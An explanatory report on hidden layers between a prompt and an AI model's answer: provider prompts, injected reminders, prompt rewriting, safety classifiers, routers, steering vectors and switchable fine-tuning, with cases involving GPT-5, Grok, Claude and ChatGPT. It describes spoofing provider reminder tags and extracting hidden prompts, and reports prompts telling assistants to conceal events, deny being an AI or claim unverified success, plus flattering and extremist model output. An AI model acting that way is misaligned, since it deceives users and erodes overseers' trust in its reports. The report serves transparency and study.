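# Undisclosed intervention layers in AI systems and the people who must predict what those systems will do

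## What happens between a prompt and an answer, and who can see it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is, selects one, and repeats. People who use a model through a chat window or an app rarely deal with the model alone, because the company that runs it, the provider, adds other components. Some add instructions to the request or check it for dangerous content, some pass it to a different model, and others inspect the answer. An intervention layer is any step outside the main model's ordinary operation that changes the request, the model's processing or the answer, or that determines which model replies.

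A developer builds a product on the provider's model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and a user types into that product. This report calls both of them "operators", meaning anyone who directs an AI system and has to predict what it will do, although some companies use the word only for developers. An operator relies on a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves, to predict what it will do next and explain what it has just done. For example, an operator might believe that a system is good at chemistry but bad at arithmetic. People build these mental models largely from the answers they get, and Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that users may attribute to the model behaviour that comes from instructions they never saw.

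Public statements about how a model should behave cover only part of the system an operator uses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explained that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a shop that sells cleaning supplies has an assistant built on a provider's model in its app. A customer types, "Why should I never mix bleach with ammonia?" The steps below follow a plausible order, but providers arrange them differently, and many skip some.

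**The provider's instructions.** The provider may place its own text ahead of everything else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reserves a "system" rank for messages that OpenAI adds. When messages conflict, the model should follow system messages over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. The provider knows what it wrote, but OpenAI says developers "may not be aware of the existence or contents of the system messages", and the customer is in no better position to know.

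**The developer's system prompt.** A system prompt is text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. The term covers both the provider's text and the developer's. The shop's prompt might give the assistant a name, cap answers at eighty words and list the products in stock. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked and reconstructed prompts from four community collections, found that operational details like these take up far more of the text than values or refusals do. The developer wrote this prompt and the provider's servers receive it. The customer normally sees neither the text nor any sign that it exists. Neumann and colleagues report that most providers keep their own prompts confidential and instruct their models not to reveal them.

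**Injected reminders.** Either company can insert instructions during the conversation, sometimes by attaching them to the customer's message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers a trial feature for system messages that apply for one turn and are then removed from the model's input. Whoever wrote the reminder knows about it, but the customer sees only the message as typed, without the text added for the model.

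Prompt rewriting automatically changes a request before it reaches the model that answers it. The shop's app might expand the customer's question into a fuller one about household hazards. The developer would know about the change, but the provider would see only the expanded text. If the provider rewrites the request after it arrives, the developer and the customer may never find out. Cutting text has a similar effect. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, and that the user may not know which parts still reach the model.

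**The input classifier.** A safety classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers and can trigger a block, a switch of model or some other intervention. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one classifier check before the main model and another after it, each requiring an extra run of the classifier. A classifier could easily mislabel a question about bleach and ammonia because it can also be read as a question about making toxic gas. The provider can see the label. The developer can see it only if the provider reports it, and the customer sees whatever the shop's app displays in response to the provider's report.

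A **router** decides which model answers a prompt. It may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. In a special case called fallback, the system hands a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer models through an API and wrote that none of them discloses route assignment in its responses. That claim is too broad for fallback at least, because Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents an API response that names the model that answered and marks the point of the handoff. This example doesn't cover routing for cost or load, and Abraham and Bucknall add that the model name in any response is the provider's own assertion, which no outsider can check. Companies disclose even less about their chatbots. Of the seven companies in the sample that ran both a chatbot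 and an API, none disclosed which dated version of a model was serving the chatbot.

The main model then produces its answer. Even in ordinary operation, some of OpenAI's models first write out a chain of reasoning that the company withholds from developers and users, except perhaps in summary.

A second classifier, the output filter, may check the answer, and can do so before the answer is complete. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that stop a reply while the developer's software is still receiving it and return a code giving the reason. Orange's *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model’s Responses* mentions that some systems also generate several candidate answers and re-rank them. The provider normally doesn't share the rejected candidates.

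Finally, the shop's app receives the text and may trim it, reformat it or add a link to the rubber gloves before displaying it. The provider knows what it sent but cannot directly see what the customer read. The customer sees only the question and the reply.

### Knowing that a layer exists, what it does, and when it acts

A provider can disclose an intervention layer in several ways, and can do one without the others. Existence disclosure means telling people that the layer exists. Content disclosure means telling them what it contains or does. Event disclosure means telling them that it has just acted on their request.

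Anthropic publishes a system prompt for its consumer apps, and the version in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic may send the model reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". The notice lists six by name, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations. It explains the purpose only of the last, which Anthropic appends to the person's message to help the model keep to its instructions. Users can therefore learn that this layer exists, but the notice does not provide for telling them when a reminder is sent. A user who gets an oddly guarded reply to a question about network security cannot tell whether the model received a cyber warning.

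Stricter filtering of particular users also makes a system's behavior harder to predict. Anthropic says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules, then relax them after a period with fewer violations. The same question from the same person could therefore fail one week and succeed the next.

Disclosure of a prompt's content can also be partial. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and the published updates do not apply to the API. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the published prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations, yet the model could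 describe rules for using it. When Willison asked the model where the rules came from, its reply cited extra blocks of instructions for whichever features are switched on. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's admission that it does not publish everything.

| Layer at Anthropic | Existence | Content | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core prompt in the consumer apps | Disclosed | One version of several | Hardly an issue, as some version opens every conversation |
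| Reminders to the model | Disclosed | Six names, one explained | No provision |
| Stricter filters for repeat violators | Disclosed | Only that sensitivity rises | No commitment |
| Classifier refusals in the API | Disclosed | The policy area, where the refusal fits a named one | Disclosed to the developer |

The last row shows why it matters who receives the disclosure. The developer's software gets a refusal code and usually a category. If the shop's app shows the customer only "Sorry, something went wrong", the customer doesn't learn about the filter and may well think the app is broken.

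### Changing the model's processing from inside

Most of the steps above alter text or select a model. A provider can also change the model's computation directly, and two techniques for doing this recur throughout the report. Both appear, alongside prompt modification, in the passage Willison (2026) quoted about Claude Fable 5. That passage concerns the limits on AI-development work that Anthropic built into the model in June 2026 and at first intended to keep invisible to users.

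The simpler technique uses a steering vector. As a model processes each token, every stage of its network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. Call the list at one stage *h*. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond roughly to traits of the text, such as formality or caution. To find one for caution, an engineer can run the model on many cautious passages and many incautious ones, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, *v*. While the model is answering, the serving software adds it in:

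h′ = h + av

Here *a* is a single number that sets the strength. With a list of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0, 1, −1) and a = 0.5, the new activations are (2, −0.5, 0), and every later stage computes from these instead of h. Setting *a* to zero leaves the model unchanged, a negative value pushes the activations in the opposite direction, and a very large one tends to produce garbled text. The method is imprecise because a direction that represents caution may also represent brevity or stiffness.

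Steering doesn't change the model's stored weights, the numbers fixed in training. It also adds no text to the conversation that someone could later find. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, contrasts it in this respect with a hidden system prompt, which takes up room in the model's input and can be exposed through extraction or a leak.

Ordinary fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and may adjust all of its billions of weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes those weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In a common version, low-rank adaptation, the engineer adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, to a large grid of weights, W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin grids of width eight hold 65,536 in total, about 0.4 per cent as many.

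Because the addition is separate from the main weights, serving software can keep one copy of the model in memory and apply the addition to only some requests. A provider could train an addition to give short, noncommittal answers about chemistry and switch it on whenever a classifier flags a question. A customer asking about bleach would then get a reply from nominally the same model that everyone else uses. Abraham and Bucknall usefully sort changes after release into three groups: changes to the model's weights, changes to the surrounding system (prompts, classifiers, routing), and differences between surfaces such as chatbot and API. A switchable set of weights blurs the line between the first two groups, because it consists of trained weights but the surrounding system decides when to apply it.

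### Four causes of an odd answer

Suppose the app tells the customer that household chemicals can be dangerous and to consult the label. The reply is true but nearly useless, and last week the same app explained the toxic gas properly. There are four broad explanations for the difference.

Between a prompt and an answer, a serving-time layer may add a reminder, rewrite the question, apply a steering vector, or fall back to a weaker model. It can do this for one request and not the next.

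Or the provider may have changed the model through training. That affects everyone who uses the new version, and the model's name may stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat", which developers use to call its model, while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the company's own Spec.

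The third candidate is an ordinary bug. Conventional software often reports a fault with an error message, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes an update to a safety filter that starts removing valid answers without producing an error, while the dashboards that track response times look normal. Because such a bug sits inside an intervention layer, it differs from a deliberate restriction only in the provider's intent, which nobody can determine from an answer.

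Finally, the model may have answered that way without any intervention. "The model's own choice" is shorthand for this and implies nothing about whether the model has a mind. Token selection usually involves some randomness, so the same question can get a full explanation once and a dismissive answer the next time. Training may also have made the model respond cautiously to certain wording.

The right response depends on the cause. Asking again may fix an unlucky answer, and a developer can sometimes avoid a retrained model by pinning a fixed version, but users need to report a bug to the provider and may need a different product to avoid a deliberate layer. These causes can look identical from outside, and Camargo gives a short proof for two of them, a deliberate layer and a retrained model. For a fixed prompt, let P be the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token,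 and let Q be any other set of probabilities that uses only tokens P allows. A model turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling to a total of one, so a layer that adds log(Q/P) to each token's score multiplies that token's probability by Q/P and produces exactly Q. A second provider could train a model that produces Q without a layer.

Suppose the original model starts a full explanation 90 per cent of the time and a brush-off 10 per cent. A layer that adds log(1/3) to the score of the first opening and log 7 to that of the second changes the split to 30 to 70. A model can also be retrained to produce the same split. An auditor cannot tell from the answers alone which system produced them, however many they collect.

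The proof shows that a perfect match is possible, but not that real layers achieve one. Camargo acknowledges that response times, access to token probabilities, controlled comparisons or inside access may reveal a layer. The proof's reasoning also applies to a bug that shifts the probabilities. The customer has less evidence than the auditor in the proof because the customer sees only a single answer.

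Providers may also struggle to tell what happened between a prompt and an answer. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* proposes that serving software tag every response with the versions of the model, prompt template, filter settings and other parts that produced it. According to the paper, mainstream systems do not do this. Without such a record, providers need a baseline of past behaviour even to notice that answers have got worse, and those systems do not keep one.

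## How do hidden instructions and rewritten prompts change what a model says?

A single odd answer is rarely enough to identify its cause, but developers and researchers have sometimes traced a model's behaviour to particular words that someone other than the user put in its input. Those words influence the model because companies train it to give some parts of the input more authority than others.

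OpenAI's Model Spec adds two levels to the ranking of system, developer and user messages. Root rules rank above all three, and nothing in a conversation can change them. Guidelines rank below all three and set defaults for matters such as tone. The model may drop a guideline when a message merely implies that it should, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. Web pages and other tool results have no authority of their own. For each request, the model should gather every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction or that a later message of the same rank has replaced.

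The cleaning-supplies shop's prompt caps answers at eighty words. If a customer asks for a full page on bleach, the model keeps to the cap, because the developer outranks the user. But if OpenAI has inserted a system message that requires a complete warning whenever toxic gas comes up, the model gives the warning, the answer runs to two hundred words, and the shop sees its assistant break the shop's rule. Under the Spec, the model should typically just ignore an overridden instruction, so the shop may get no explanation.

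This is harder to notice because developers usually call the text they send a "system prompt", as do many tools, even though OpenAI gives that text only developer-level authority.

### A date that the developer never sent

*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes two calls made to GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in August 2025. The first contained only the words "current date", and GPT-5 correctly replied "2025-08-15". A language model has no clock and its weights do not change from day to day, so the date had to be in hidden text added to its input. The second call added Willison's own system prompt, "speak french", and GPT-5 gave the same date in French, which showed that his prompt had not replaced the hidden text.

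Another developer, Tommy Hughes, had obtained what looked like that text. Besides the date, it described the model as an assistant accessed through an API and set its default "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale of 1 to 10, which developers and users could override. It also contained an unexplained line, "Juice: 64". Willison could not confirm the wording but thought it accurate, partly because similar text had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting without suggesting a number, the reply was about 3 out of 10.

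A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, also reported a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 and an instruction to avoid Markdown, LaTeX and tables unless someone explicitly asked for them. Markdown is the plain-text notation that many apps turn into headings and code blocks. One developer in the thread could not get code blocks out of GPT-5 without a special prompt, and thought it performed so badly in third-party apps that GPT-3.5, a much older model, would do better. If OpenAI did give the model this instruction, it may have caused some of what the developer took for a weakness of the model.

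In Willison's two calls, the hidden date was compatible with the developer's request for French, but later tests put hidden text and developer instructions in conflict. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a forum thread from February 2026, a developer who needed a fixed date for a test instructed four models to behave as though it were 6 February. GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models complied. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February and explained that the system message outranked the developer's. The Spec ranks instructions, but it is debatable whether a date alone counts as one. GPT-5 mini treated it as an instruction and GPT-5.2 did not, so the developer could not have predicted their answers from the ranking.

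The clearest case is from August 2026, and a developer in Bogotá reported it in the forum post *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. The developer's system message gave the local time, 10:39 p.m. on Thursday 13 August, and the user's message asked for the day and date. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered Thursday, and OpenAI counted 61 input tokens. The developer then sent the same request with OpenAI's web search tool attached. The model did not use the tool, but it answered Friday, which was already the day in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the input count rose to 4,497 tokens. The token counts show, without relying on the model's account of itself, that the input now included about 4,400 tokens the developer had not written.

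The developer tried seven fixes, including a stronger instruction and the tool's time-zone setting, but the answer was still Friday. The product was writing the next day's date into users' reminders only in the evening, so testing it in the morning would not have revealed the error.

Hidden text can also be wrong. In another thread, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a developer found that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, cited its system prompt as the reason, and would not confirm later facts. OpenAI's documentation put the cutoff fourteen months later, at 31 August 2025. A respondent who offered to raise the matter with OpenAI's team reproduced the error and thought that the platform's own prompt might explain it.

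OpenAI had faced this complaint before GPT-5. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a writer speaking for the company confirmed that it appended a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to developers' system messages for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI added the sentence because the model made more mistakes about recent events without it, and the company did not expect every developer to read the documentation and add it themselves. The writer called the failure to document this "a miss" and favoured a public page listing every such change.

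OpenAI's documentation since then is narrower. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, which Willison (2026) noted in *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* that April, advises developers to leave out the current date because the model already knows it in UTC. This discloses one effect of the hidden text, but not where the date comes from, what accompanies it, or which date takes precedence when the developer supplies another. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide for the next generation, mentions neither a supplied date nor a hidden prompt. It strongly recommends that developers audit the files their model can read for instructions that might influence it, because GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to them, but developers can audit only the text they can see.

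OpenAI has made firmer promises about its own consumer products. In 2026 it restated its commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. In the Spec, OpenAI also promises users of those products further transparency when it uses system messages to change behaviour significantly. It encourages developers to follow the same principles but does not extend the promise to them, so the promise did not cover the GPT-5 text.

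### The same fact in a different place

Hidden text can change an answer without containing a command. An app with a memory feature might store the fact that a customer is a Christian or a trade unionist and put it in the system prompt of a conversation where the customer never mentioned it. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model responds differently when such a fact is in the system prompt than when the customer states it directly.

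The study used six models from 2024, one larger and one smaller each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and fifty descriptions of people, covering race, religion, politics, union membership, health, and sex and sexuality. In one condition, the system prompt described the person the model was talking to, and in another, the user's message said "I am" followed by the description. Each model wrote 200 words about every group for every audience, and a separate program scored how negative each text was.

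For each group a model described, the researchers calculated the spread between its highest and lowest negativity scores across audiences. They then averaged the spreads over all groups and compared the results when the audience was identified in the system prompt with those when it was identified in the user's message. The system prompt produced a wider spread in five of the six models. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, while GPT-4o had a difference of 0.127 and GPT-4o mini had practically none (−0.003). When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the user's message supplied the same identity, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from both left and right.

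In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases for a scarce resource, such as a donated organ, in forty scenarios. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, this is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. When the identity was in the system prompt, the model also wrote its reasoning in imitation dialect without being asked. Across all the scenarios, five of the six models produced rankings that differed more from their baseline when the explicit identity was in the system prompt.

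The comparison has a flaw that the title obscures. The system-prompt version stated who the user was and also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user-message version contained no such instruction. Some of the difference, and perhaps most of it in the passages about centrists, could therefore come from the extra instruction rather than the position. This makes the experiment a weak measurement of position alone. It still bears on hidden prompts, because a developer could easily write that instruction and the user would see only a slanted answer.

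### What commercial prompts contain

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), short for Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance, is the largest audit of system prompts in this report. It examined the prompts of 88 commercial AI products, including chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous agents. The prompts came from six public collections of leaked and officially released text on the code-sharing site GitHub. To check that the prompts were genuine, the researchers questioned the collections' maintainers and looked for second copies. They found second copies of 50 prompts, but only 22 of these overlapped with their copies by more than 70 per cent, partly because the collections had captured different versions.

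The researchers sorted instructions along eight dimensions and marked each as protective of users or problematic. The examples below paraphrase real prompts.

| Dimension | Protective | Problematic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Never imply that you have a body | Never say you are an AI language model |
| Truthfulness | Never make things up | Skip a trigger that makes no sense and don't tell the user |
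| Privacy | Warn users that others will see shared data | Work the user's data into answers without revealing that you have it |
| Safety of actions | Never suggest a harmful command | If a command shows no output, assume it worked |
| User agency | Do only what the user asked | Steer the conversation somewhere new, unasked |
| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above user requests | Enforce no additional content policies |
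| Harm prevention | Respond to signs of distress | Refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
| Fairness | Stay polite and neutral | Consider yourself uncensored, even if offensive |

Claude Opus 4.6 proposed candidate passages, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts decided the labels, marking an instruction as problematic only when all three agreed. The final dataset has 2,420 entries, 2,346 protective and 74 problematic, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 3,249 instructions. An instruction that involves two dimensions counts as two entries. Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, 21 had protective instructions in all eight dimensions, and 34 had at least one problematic instruction.

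The entries that hide an event from the user are the most troubling for anyone trying to predict a system. A coding assistant that assumes a command succeeded when it returns no output will report success without evidence. A chatbot that uses personal data without disclosing it will seem to guess well. User agency problems were the most common, affecting 18.2 per cent of products, often because a coding tool or agent was instructed to act without asking first.

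These totals have limited value. Anthropic had the best result on both measures, averaging 62.3 protective entries per product and 0.1 problematic ones, but its prompts are very long, and longer prompts tend to contain more protective entries. A Claude model also made the first selection, although people could reject its proposals and add their own. Most importantly, Lin and colleagues read prompts and did not test behaviour, so they counted protective instructions even if a model ignores them. The sample also leans towards products whose prompts people could obtain, so the share of all commercial prompts with a problematic instruction could be higher or lower than 34 in 88.

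### Grok's prompt in 2025

A provider can edit a prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, and change every conversation from then on. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is an example of how such edits can affect a model's answers.

In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement on X, xAI said someone had changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot without authorization on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its internal policies. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, require review before employees could alter them, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

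In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. On 12 July, xAI blamed an update to software upstream of the bot, separate from the underlying language model, that had restored obsolete instructions for about sixteen hours. These included directions to reply like a human and reflect the tone of the post, and xAI said they had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues link the "unauthorized changes" explanation to the July incident, but xAI gave it for the one in May.

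xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, removing parts and observing the result. A user could not have done that. From outside, an extremist reply looked like something the model had learned in training, and the published prompts didn't settle the matter, because the fault lay in the software that assembled the instructions.

The published edits show how quickly Grok's instructions changed. Neumann and colleagues reproduce four from a single week. On 9 July xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a line permitting politically incorrect responses on the same condition. On 15 July it removed a passage that allowed vulgarity and added an instruction that answers must not rest on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI explained that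 Grok 4, when users asked for its opinion, had been searching for what Musk or the company thought. Someone who tried Grok on 8 July and again on 16 July used a system with the same name but different instructions.

Other companies also use prompts to make quick changes. In 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to curb a version of GPT-4o that had become too flattering. Anthropic's published prompts at first permitted some sexual or violent themes in creative writing, but within months they prohibited graphic content.

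### Reminders in the user's own message

A system prompt normally comes at the start of a conversation, and its influence can fade as the conversation grows. To counter this in Claude, Anthropic adds a "long-conversation reminder" to the end of the person's latest message. Users who obtained its text in 2025 reported that it included instructions to avoid flattery and emojis, assess ideas critically, and look out for signs of mania or psychosis. Some complained that a warm conversation had turned clinical without warning.

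A chat model receives a series of messages, each labelled with its source. A reminder placed inside the user's message carries the user's label, and only a pair of tags around the text shows that Anthropic wrote it. If Claude overlooks the tags, it may respond as if the user had asked for harsher criticism. The user can't see the reminder, so they have no way to make sense of the reply.

A user can also type the same tags, so a model may mistake the user's text for a real reminder. In the system prompt it published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic told the model to be cautious with tagged text in a user's message if the text encouraged it to act against its values. Anthropic also said it would never send a reminder that loosened the model's restrictions. Messages with their own system label, which Anthropic has been trying out for developers, avoid this ambiguity.

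*TO OPENAI*, a related complaint from a developer, objects that OpenAI's file search tool inserts reminders that "the user uploaded files" when the developer supplied them. In the cleaning shop's app, such a reminder could lead the assistant to thank a customer for sending in the shop's own safety manual.

### Rewritten image requests

A reminder leaves the user's words intact, but image generators have changed the request itself. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures more diverse when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. The announcement did not explain how the technique worked, but users soon concluded that the system was adding words like "black" or "female" to their prompts, partly because such words appeared as lettering in some pictures. The aim was defensible, since the unmodified model tended to draw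 the same kind of person for a given job. But when the system added words, a user trying to learn how DALL-E responded to a prompt was seeing its response to a different prompt.

When OpenAI released DALL-E 3 through its API in November 2023, a language model rewrote every prompt, for safety and to add detail, and developers could not turn this off. The API returned the new wording in a field called "revised_prompt", so a developer who asked for "a cat" and got a ginger cat on a sunny windowsill could see that the rewrite had added the windowsill.

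In February 2024, a similar aim led Google's Gemini app to produce racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers and of America's founders. The app also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, wrote in a public account that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended. Users and reporters attributed the pictures to hidden prompt rewriting. Raghavan mentioned only tuning, which could mean rewriting, training or both, so Google never publicly settled which layer had failed.

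By 2025 both companies had made prompt rewriting an ordinary, documented feature for developers. OpenAI's image tool used a language model to revise the request and returned the revised prompt with the picture. Google's developer service for its Imagen models rewrote prompts by default, but developers could turn this off, and the service returned the new wording when the original prompt was short. Developers can therefore learn both that a prompt was changed and how, which OpenAI's hidden date stamp did not allow. People using a finished app see the revised prompt only if its developer passes it on. Otherwise, they may keep rephrasing a request that another model will rewrite again. Researchers have begun to test how this affects users' sense of control.

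## When does a filter or a different model answer instead?

A rewritten prompt still reaches the model that the user or developer chose, but a safety classifier or a router can divert a request before it gets there. The person then gets a refusal, a stock message or another model's answer.

### Score, threshold, action

A classifier reads a message, often with some of the conversation around it, and gives it a score, say between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles what the provider wants to catch. Suppose the provider has set the threshold for chemical weapons at 0.6, and the cleaning shop's customer who asks why bleach and ammonia don't mix gets a score of 0.64. The software intervenes because the score is above the threshold. If the customer had asked whether to rinse the floor between the two products, the score might have been 0.41 and the main model would have answered as usual. The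 scores only place one message higher on the classifier's scale than the other, so 0.64 doesn't necessarily mean a 64 per cent chance that the customer wants to make poison gas.

The provider decides separately what happens above the threshold. The software can block the request and return a refusal or an error code, replace the answer with fixed text such as a crisis line's number, or send the request to another model.

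Routers also switch models for reasons unrelated to safety. ChatGPT's router, introduced in 2025, chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. Usage limits can also trigger a switch. In March, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) that paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking would get GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the menu. When the company retired GPT-5.1 that month, existing conversations continued with its successors.

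People notice when a filter blocks a reply because they don't get what they asked for. If a different model answers instead, they may never notice unless the provider labels the reply, because it looks ordinary and appears in the same window.

### Why most flagged messages can be innocent

Moving a classifier's threshold trades missed targets against false alarms. Recall is the share of real targets it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real targets. Precision can be very low even when recall is high and the false-positive rate is low.

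OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A million messages would then include 500 with such signs and 999,500 without. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It would flag 450 of the 500 but also 9,995 of the others, so only 4.3 per cent of its flags would be correct. The table shows how this might change as the provider raises the threshold. The recall and false-positive rates are illustrative.

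| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Targets flagged | Innocent messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| Medium | 75% | 0.1% | 375 | about 1,000 | 27% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 250 | about 100 | 71% |

If p is the share of messages that are real targets, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

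When p is tiny, most flags are correct only if f is below about rp. With 90 per cent recall, that means at most one false alarm per roughly 2,200 innocent messages.

The high threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the classifier miss half of the messages it is meant to find. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A ratio of 22 false alarms to each real case seems acceptable for displaying a crisis line but much too high for closing accounts.

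Small error rates also add up for each person. At 1 per cent, someone who sends 100 innocent messages has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) if errors are independent. In practice, they cluster by subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 1.50 per cent on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05 per cent on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough at chemistry. With error rates like those, a research chemist could trigger the filter on about one question in four, while the shop's customers rarely triggered it.

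### ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, OpenAI began switching some ChatGPT messages to a different model even when the user had picked one. This mattered most to people who used GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model before GPT-5. That spring, OpenAI had curbed a flattering version of GPT-4o that, according to the technology site The Decoder, affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* connects the new routing with American lawsuits over the suicide of a teenager whose note ChatGPT had allegedly offered to help write.

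Some users had complained that GPT-5 was less emotional than GPT-4o, and a few spoke of losing a boyfriend or girlfriend. OpenAI let them return to GPT-4o. Many people who chose GPT-4o that September therefore probably wanted the kind of conversation that most worried OpenAI.

OpenAI had announced the routing on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In the company's tests, reasoning models had applied safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate. The announcement outlined the routing but included no promise to tell users when it happened.

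On 27 September a user on X reported that ChatGPT was passing messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented. The name appeared in the replies' metadata. The next day, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges between ChatGPT and one user, who had selected GPT-5 and called the chatbot "Nexus". GPT-5 answered the message "Distil that last reply for me", but gpt-5-chat-safety answered the message "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" and another telling Nexus that something was welcome.

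Lex concluded that any emotional or personal wording triggered the router, and that this contradicted OpenAI's stated policy. The log doesn't establish either claim. The two requests to distil a reply came from an ordinary chat history rather than a controlled test, so earlier messages may have affected the result. A router aimed only at acute distress would also switch many harmless messages, as the arithmetic above shows, and OpenAI had given acute distress as only one example of a sensitive conversation. Still, the log is good evidence that an undocumented model answered some cheerful, harmless messages instead of the model the user had selected.

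Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", which sounds broader than acute distress. The router judged each message separately, and any switch away from the default model was temporary. For example, someone might select GPT-4o and get a lentil soup recipe from it. If they then write that the soup brings back memories of their father, who has just died, the router could switch them to a stricter model. It could return them to GPT-4o when they next ask how long to simmer the lentils, all without any change to their settings.

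Turley also said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but asking was a poor way to find out. The router processes each message separately, so the question "Which model are you?" may go to GPT-4o even if another model wrote the previous reply. A model can also be wrong about its own name.

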